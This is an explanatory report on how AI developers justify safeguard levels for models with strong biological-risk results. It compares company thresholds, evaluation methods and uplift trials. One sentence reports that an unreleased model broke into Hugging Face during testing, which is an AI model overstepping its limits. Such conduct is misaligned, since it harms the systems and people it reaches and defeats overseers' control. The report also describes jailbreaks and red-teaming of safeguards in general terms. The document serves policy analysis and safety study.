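# How AI developers justify safeguard levels for models with strong biological-risk results

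## What is a safeguard level, and why does biological risk lead the debate?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. They use the results to decide which protections a model needs before the public can use it. A safeguard level is a defined set of these protections, matched to how dangerous the developer judges the model's capabilities to be. Anthropic, for instance, calls its baseline level AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and its enhanced level ASL-3.

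A safeguard level usually combines deployment safeguards with security safeguards. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse by users. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous exchanges with filters, and checking accounts. Security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the files that make it run. A developer needs both, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without the filters.

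Developers worry about uplift, the extra help a model gives a person beyond what they could get without it, for example from the internet. A model that only repeats what someone could find with a search engine in a few minutes provides very little uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

The practice of tying protections to tested abilities dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, formulated the first version early that year with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano, according to the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. It published the idea that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The first company policy, version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, appeared the same month and modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous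 organisms. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the upper AI levels were meant for systems nobody had built. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it to newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are ready. Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about the danger could sign up to the same text, since it would require protections soon if dangerous models arrived soon, and little more than testing if they did not. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted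 twelve published by December 2025.

### From a threat to a set of safeguards

The reasoning behind a decision has five steps: a threat model, a threshold, tests, a determination and a set of safeguards. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early mistake affects every later step.

A threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to harm, covering who the attacker is, what they lack and what the AI would supply. Karnofsky gives the example of someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise, who gets from an AI model the interactive advice that would otherwise have to come from a human expert. He suggests drawing the line where that person would have a substantial chance of succeeding, for instance more than 10 percent. An account like this can be wrong. The more likely attacker may be a trained scientist or a state programme,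 or the real obstacle may be something that advice does not help with. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on “hard-to-test assumptions” about the routes to a weapon.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability, based on the threat model, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Developers could instead have set thresholds by the probability of an attack or the amount of computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why most chose capability as a compromise. The probability of an attack is closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. The Forum found that its members' thresholds were mostly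 variations on one question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

Two parts of that wording cause problems. “Significantly” has no agreed meaning, so each developer uses its own judgment and outsiders cannot easily compare the results. The comparison with other resources also depends on which resources testers choose. If they compare each model with whatever is available at the time, the gap can stay small from year to year while the absolute amount of help grows a great deal. Some developers therefore compare models with the online resources of a fixed past year. The baseline then stays constant, but it becomes less and less like what an attacker can actually use.

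The ideal test would give determined novices a laboratory and an AI model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Because this would be too dangerous to run, developers use substitutes such as harmless laboratory work, written planning exercises and sets of questions. Most of these are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one, so a poor score supports a rule-out, a finding that the model is clearly below the threshold. A good score is weaker evidence, since the model might still fail at the real task. Much of the difficulty in justifying safeguard levels arises because improving models pass the easy tests, and developers then lose their simplest argument for the lower level.

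Scores can also be too low or too high. Testers will underrate a model if they put too little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out its full ability. If the training data included similar questions, the model will seem more capable than it is. METR worried about this from the beginning, and was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

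The determination is the developer's formal judgment on whether the model has reached the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a single test is unlikely to settle the matter, and it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. The person who weighs the mixed results normally works for the company that wants to release the model, and must also decide how to treat doubt. Anthropic chose caution with Claude Opus 4. It says in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the model would help them.

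Finally, safeguards may not provide the protection their level is meant to ensure. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get round a model's restrictions. In 2024, Karnofsky described getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an unsolved problem. Safeguards are also hard to test. OpenAI points out that most people skilled at jailbreaking do not know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of jailbreaking, so it pairs them up for its most sophisticated exercises. In security, one poor practice among many good ones can be enough to let the model's weights leak.

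### Why developers put biology first

Anthropic found in July 2025 that every safety framework from a leading developer referred to biological risk, even though general-purpose chatbots are not biology tools and criminals already have many other uses for them.

Biological risk leads the debate mainly because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike a bomb or a chemical release. Anthropic places biological risk among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and reports that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

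Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment paper that scarce expertise has also been a form of protection, because few people know how to make a given weapon and fewer still would want to. An AI model that could stand in for the expert would remove that protection, since anyone with access to the model could get expert advice. National security specialists seem to share the concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 such specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, and the respondents saw the lower barrier for less-skilled groups and states as the chief threat. The survey records opinions, so it cannot show that the barrier has dropped.

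A biological attack can also come without warning. Preparation for one can look like ordinary research, and Bettelheim and Owens describe a threat assessment in which Anthropic reported disrupting five possible cases of weapons-related use and acknowledged how hard it is to determine a user's intent. A company can watch small harms from fraud or spam accumulate and adjust, but the first clear sign of a pandemic weapon might be the attack itself. OpenAI says this is why it will not wait for such an event before deciding how much protection is enough.

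### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. They think the main barriers are physical: obtaining materials and a laboratory, and having the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and rarely write down. The industry partly agrees. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough, and OpenAI calls physical access a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

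The best evidence on the sceptical side comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, about half with the leading AI models of the day and the rest with the internet only. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from a modest loss to a 2.6-fold gain. Only nine people completed the workflow, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It still counts against the idea that a mid-2025 model could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

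Anthropic replies that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have already weakened the material barriers. In its own trials, people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon scored much higher with Claude than with the internet alone, but writing a plan doesn't test hands-on skill. A 2024 laboratory pilot did test it and found no uplift. Anthropic still saw some support for its view in the pilot, because everyone did surprisingly well, including the participants without AI, which suggested that unwritten skill matters less than people suppose. But the pilot had eight participants and fairly basic procedures, and Hong and colleagues found low completion rates in a much larger and harder trial, which is evidence against Anthropic's view.

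Time has weakened the sceptical evidence more than these replies have. The trial used models from the summer of 2025. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, released a year later, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic bases that judgment on its capability assessments, and strong results on them do not establish that a novice could finish the laboratory work. Still, a null result for much weaker models gives little reason to be less concerned about the current ones.

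The dispute affects where policymakers should focus protection. If materials are the main bottleneck, controls on the sale of synthetic DNA may do more good than chatbot filters. Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. But an AI developer cannot impose those controls, so it has to set its safeguards according to the controls that exist now.

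### Why not give every model the highest level?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to an older, less capable Claude model. This very broad protection also disrupted harmless work. Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, writes in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026) that he asked Fable to plan the translation of a widely used RNA-analysis program from one programming language to another, and the filter immediately rejected the request on safety grounds. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that other users had harmless requests blocked and sessions stop in the middle of a task.

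Better engineering can remove some of these errors. An update in August cut the number of rerouted biology queries by about 85 percent. Other cases are hard in principle, because the same work can serve medicine or help someone cause harm. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker who hides their purpose will also stop some people doing this kind of research. Anthropic still advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

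Strong safeguards also take money and time. Developers have to build and run the filters, pay people to review flagged conversations, hire specialists to attack the defences, and secure the systems that hold the weights. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it used a crude one to release the model sooner. Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments depends on developers avoiding this expense for weaker models, since safeguards have no benefit when a model cannot help an attacker.

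Overly strict safeguards inconvenience many people slightly and sometimes seriously hinder a research project, and those people notice at once and complain. When safeguards are too weak, there is usually no visible harm until the one case in which they may contribute to a catastrophe. A developer that adjusts its filters in response to complaints will therefore feel steady pressure to loosen them, whether or not the underlying risk has changed.

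## Where does each developer draw the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and this section takes their wording from the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

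| Threshold | Who gets help, and with what | Compared with | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical training, in making or obtaining known weapons and deploying them, with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team, in developing and deploying a novel weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
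| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, in developing a highly dangerous novel threat; or nobody, if the model can run the whole production cycle itself | Not stated | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
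| Google DeepMind: CCL for weapons uplift | Actors with low to medium resources, causing additional expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios | Internal review of the case for safety before general release, and stronger security |

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members and found that their lower thresholds are similar, having converged on whether a model helps people who are not experts. Companies differ in what they must do once a model crosses a threshold, and in details of wording that matter when a model is near it.

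### Capabilities, scenarios and estimated risk

The Forum distinguishes three bases for a threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through a difficult process. An outcome or scenario threshold depends on whether the model would make a particular harmful event possible. A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

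A scenario keeps attention on the harm itself, but an attacker may take a route the scenario leaves out. A capability threshold covers unforeseen routes, but sometimes requires expensive safeguards for a model that would not lead to more attacks. Risk estimates are still too unreliable to replace either. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use capability thresholds, while Google DeepMind's level combines what a model gives an attacker, reference scenarios and expected harm.

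### Anthropic: from required safeguards to published plans

Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to upgrade a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 if the model reached the biological threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about models at those levels.

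Anthropic had been loosening the rule for some time. Version 1.0 specified tests in advance, required them every three months and included a safety margin for models scaled up sixfold. Version 2.0, in October 2024, instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. The late round was easy to identify as a breach because the policy set a specific interval, but it would be much harder to show that a company had breached a requirement to make a good argument.

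In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May it narrowed the range of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. In Anthropic's threat model, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic argued that this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions, than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet the standard.

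Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed the structure of the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear, and a long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results. One original purpose of the policy was to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain evidence persuaded few people. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

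The higher levels also looked out of reach for a company acting alone. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights and judged the top one, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

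For each threshold, Anthropic now lists both the protections it plans to use itself and those it recommends for all frontier developers. For CB-1, the two lists nearly match. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifier guards (separate models that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. It expects these to satisfy its industry recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

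For CB-2, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry differs from its own plan. It recommends protections strong enough that even well-staffed and well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which probably means security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It could therefore release a model that had crossed CB-2 under weaker protections than it recommends for the industry and still comply with its policy.

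Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing catastrophic risk across its models and safeguards. In it, the company must discuss whether it thinks its models have crossed a threshold, whether it meets the matching recommendation, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards as described in the report or disclose noteworthy changes. The policy therefore relies somewhat less on capability thresholds and more on judgments of overall risk.

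Anthropic still has a firm duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most advanced model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must match them. Both duties apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which it defines by the ability to automate AI research, so even an alarming biological result does not trigger either duty on its own. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

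Anthropic has since reported crossing the AI-research threshold, which gives an idea of how the new system works. It based this judgment on its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to a share-offering document of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had stated with some uncertainty in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. For this threshold, Anthropic plans security research, closer monitoring of its AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports, but no automatic stop.

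Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic gave up a binding promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen". The decision still has some merit, because a company that cannot keep a promise is likely to redefine it, and the 2025 edits were small steps in that direction. Publishing two lists at least makes the gap visible. But under the old policy, outsiders who learned that a model had crossed a threshold knew which protections it had to have. For CB-2, they can now be sure of little beyond ASL-3.

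At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, approve each risk report and decide on any deployment that depends on it. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when marginal risk is a major part of Anthropic's case, meaning that it argues its models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

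Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, including a rewording of CB-2 in May. Some changes strengthened oversight, since the Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Others reduced it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised comments from separate internal reviewers and gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted reports. In Version 3.4, it promises internal feedback, but not necessarily from separate reviewers, and guarantees the unredacted text to at least 200 employees.

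### OpenAI: a firmer rule that depends on judgment

OpenAI has kept the older kind of commitment, which makes release and development conditional on safeguards. If a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

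OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. If all the scores stay below their preset levels, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold. If any score reaches its preset level, the group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so a high score alone does not make a model High.

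OpenAI's advisory group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It may seek outside opinions but is not required to. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. As at Anthropic, executives normally make the final decision.

It is less clear who at OpenAI now does the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

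AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 text, found it better organised than its predecessor but "totally inadequate", especially on the risk of models acting against their developers. The review also said that OpenAI does not state how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework is not much of a commitment. This objection is fair, because although OpenAI describes in some detail how it will assess safeguards, the word "sufficiently" leaves the people applying the framework to set the standard.

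OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI must first confirm that a competitor has done this, while Anthropic loosened its commitments in advance. Even when OpenAI does not invoke this provision, its advisory group considers other companies' deployments when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

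The halt at Critical was first tested in 2026, when OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced on 18 August that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

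So the rule slowed the company down, but only for weeks. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it made the Astra determination under the 2025 version. It therefore had to decide what counted as a Critical safeguard when the model was already finished or nearly finished. The same could happen in biology, where the 2025 framework also doesn't specify the Critical safeguards.

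In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a category for further research, partly because an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get. It kept biology among the risks with formal thresholds, so it evidently thinks the physical barriers that sceptics point to offer much less protection there.

### Google DeepMind: warnings set below the threshold

For each Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold, a test result below the level itself that signals a model may be getting close. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses it more closely and makes preparations, then judges whether it has reached the level. OpenAI's indicative scores instead mark the point at which a model may already have crossed the line. A similar score could therefore mean that a model is approaching the line at one company but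 may have crossed it at the other.

If a Google DeepMind model reaches the biological level, staff must prepare an argument that its safeguards are adequate, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. For this level, the company recommends security that corresponds to the second of RAND's five levels. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has warned that one developer's security measures lose much of their value to society if others do not adopt similar ones.

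In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which it monitors alongside its critical capability levels. This brings its scheme a little closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have two biological thresholds. The similarity is loose because their second threshold is higher than the first and concerns novel weapons.

### Other developers

Meta's February 2025 framework is the clearest example of thresholds based on outcomes. It describes catastrophic events, including the spread of biological weapons to less skilled people, and sets thresholds by how much a model would help bring them about. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these events if it could not reduce the risk. If the model would help significantly but not enable the event, Meta would keep it internal until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold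 for stopping development hard to meet, since a company can argue that an attacker would have had another way to cause the event.

A model crosses Amazon's threshold, also from February 2025, if it gives expert-level interactive instruction that goes beyond what public research and tools offer and so enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, grades models from low to critical by how much they would help someone seeking such a weapon. Models in the top two grades need mitigations that reduce the risk, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release them.

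SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, took another approach in August 2025 by requiring that its system answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This limit applies to the safeguards and does not measure how dangerous the model would be without them, so a very capable model that refuses well in ordinary testing could pass while a weak one that refuses badly fails. Others could check the result, but it depends heavily on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to get round the refusals.

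In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. The count therefore included no biological threshold from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which make some of the best models with downloadable weights. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a risk framework in July 2025 that covers biological threats, but it does not bind the companies. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross.

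### How two companies can classify equal models differently

Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people, and OpenAI asks whether it gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Neither company says in numbers how much help that is, as Karnofsky did when he suggested a 10 percent chance of success. "Counterfactual" adds a comparison with what the person could have done without the model, and the companies use different baselines for this. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it still counts help that people now take for granted. Anthropic names no baseline for CB-1. For CB-2 it suggests the AI models of 2023, which were already useful for answering scientific questions. Amazon compares with whatever is publicly available, so its baseline rises each time someone releases a better free model.

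The companies' thresholds also cover different parts of an attack and different amounts of harm. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating a known threat, while CB-1 covers making or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe harm, but Anthropic refers to catastrophe, its general term for the most extreme harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems.

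OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic could in good faith classify the same model differently. Suppose a model could help a science graduate produce a known biological agent but was little use in planning its release, that an attack would probably kill a few thousand people, and that free models already offered most of the same help. OpenAI would have good grounds for classifying the model as High. Under its own wording, Amazon could reasonably place it below the line, because it adds little to public tools and offers little help with releasing the agent. Anthropic's text could support either answer, depending on which baseline its staff chose and whether they considered a few thousand deaths catastrophic.

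The higher thresholds differ more. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model meets it by replacing scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, even if the model could not replace a leading specialist in every part of the work. The second is by being able to carry out the whole production of a regulated agent without human help. Being able to produce a long-known agent this way would make a model Critical at OpenAI but would not by itself meet CB-2.

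Such a difference would have large practical effects, because OpenAI would have to halt development, while Anthropic would keep the ASL-3 protections that its strongest models already have. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but that also gives the company more reason to choose the lower classification when a case is doubtful. Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that a model has crossed CB-2, but the admission would also constrain it less.

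## What can biological-risk evaluations show?

Developers weigh four kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold: question benchmarks, longer tasks that the model does alone, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials, which compare people who use a model with people who do not. The quick tests bear little resemblance to a real attack. More realistic tests take so long that newer models are often released before the results are available.

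### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so a computer can mark the answers. It measures what a model knows and how well it reasons about written problems. Three appear most often in developers' reports: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, rates VCT well above the other two. VCT tests practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, while LAB-Bench covers biology research in general and WMDP resembles a textbook quiz.

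METR (2026) estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Once a benchmark exists, developers can rerun it on every new model. Outsiders can also compare scores across companies and over time, which they can't do with any other kind of test.

A low score supports ruling out a dangerous capability, provided the testers elicited the model's abilities well enough. A high score could come from a model that would coach a novice very well, or from one that answers well only when a specialist has set out the problem in the right terms. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

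High scores on biological-risk benchmarks are now normal. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in 2025 and beat 94 percent of the experts. On most of the public benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, models scored below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

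### Longer tasks done by the model alone

In these tests, the model gets a goal, usually with some software tools, and must carry out many linked steps without help. Testers measure whether it can plan, detect its own errors and finish the task. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio connected the test to a real laboratory. Over several rounds of experiments, GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a common, harmless laboratory method 79-fold.

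Such tasks take more expert time to write and grade than questions do, and cost much more when each round needs laboratory work. Success shows that the model can do the computer-based part of the work without relying on a user to ask the right things, but it reveals little about whether a beginner could do the physical part. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it refused. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran four models on a long virology task and scored every refusal as zero, so a low average there could partly reflect the models' safeguards.

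### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers judge how much a model's answers would help an attacker. They can spot a subtle error that would ruin a plan, or advice they would expect only from an experienced colleague. Grading against an answer key misses both. The main drawback of red-teaming is that it takes up the time of scarce experts.

An alarming verdict from several specialists deserves weight, but experts are better at judging whether advice is correct than at predicting what a beginner would do with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The 17 virologists' median forecast was that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. People with good forecasting records but no special knowledge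 of virology came much closer, predicting 16 percent.

A panel's reassuring verdict is harder to rely on, because other specialists might have asked better questions. Outsiders also struggle to compare different panels' opinions, and some developers say little about who was on the panel. Ho and Berg could not tell from OpenAI's report on o3 whether the people who red-teamed the model's biological safeguards were experts.

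### What Epoch AI found in developers' reports

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight developers had published about biological testing by June 2025. Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten tests for Claude Opus 4, two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta reported testing its Llama 4 models but gave almost no detail, and Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests.

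Readers had to trust the company on most tests other than public benchmarks. Anthropic published the most. For its trial of weapon-acquisition planning, it said that a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet would signal significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25 percent, so the threshold would be 125 percent. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. Some secrecy is reasonable when details could help an attacker, but the range of a scoring scale seems unlikely to. Ho and Berg note that a developer has a reason to test lightly or report little, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and expense.

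They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. These judgments are consistent because Anthropic had asked whether it could rule the danger out, and the tests were too weak to do that. When evidence is this ambiguous, the decision depends mostly on whether a developer requires proof of danger before raising its safeguards or proof of safety before leaving them unchanged. The first standard will rarely lead to stronger safeguards, while the second will do so for almost any strong model.

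Ho and Berg expected that answering the sceptics would take trials in a physical laboratory.

### Trials with people

The earlier trials tested planning. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the research organisation RAND had teams play attackers and draft plans, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. RAND reported that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". OpenAI ran its own planning trial with GPT-4 that winter and found small gains that were not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) warned that both experiments had such extensive limitations that they were more useful for designing later research than as conclusive evidence. RAND, for example, had only 15 groups of three people.

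The higher scores in Anthropic's 2025 planning trials came with substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's finding to better models, which probably explain most of it. But Anthropic's participants also used a version of Claude without safeguards, and removing safeguards makes a model more helpful for this purpose whatever its underlying ability.

The 153 novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were mostly undergraduates. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They attended 39 four-hour sessions, where they received objectives but no instructions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

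The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. At the start, the current models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results are almost entirely about models from the first half of 2025.

Although AI did not raise the completion rate, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked and finished one core task about six days sooner. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users thought less of the models' help at the end than near the beginning.

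The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, far higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models of the same period, but only on computer-based tasks. Ten people from non-science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5, which is still a large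 effect.

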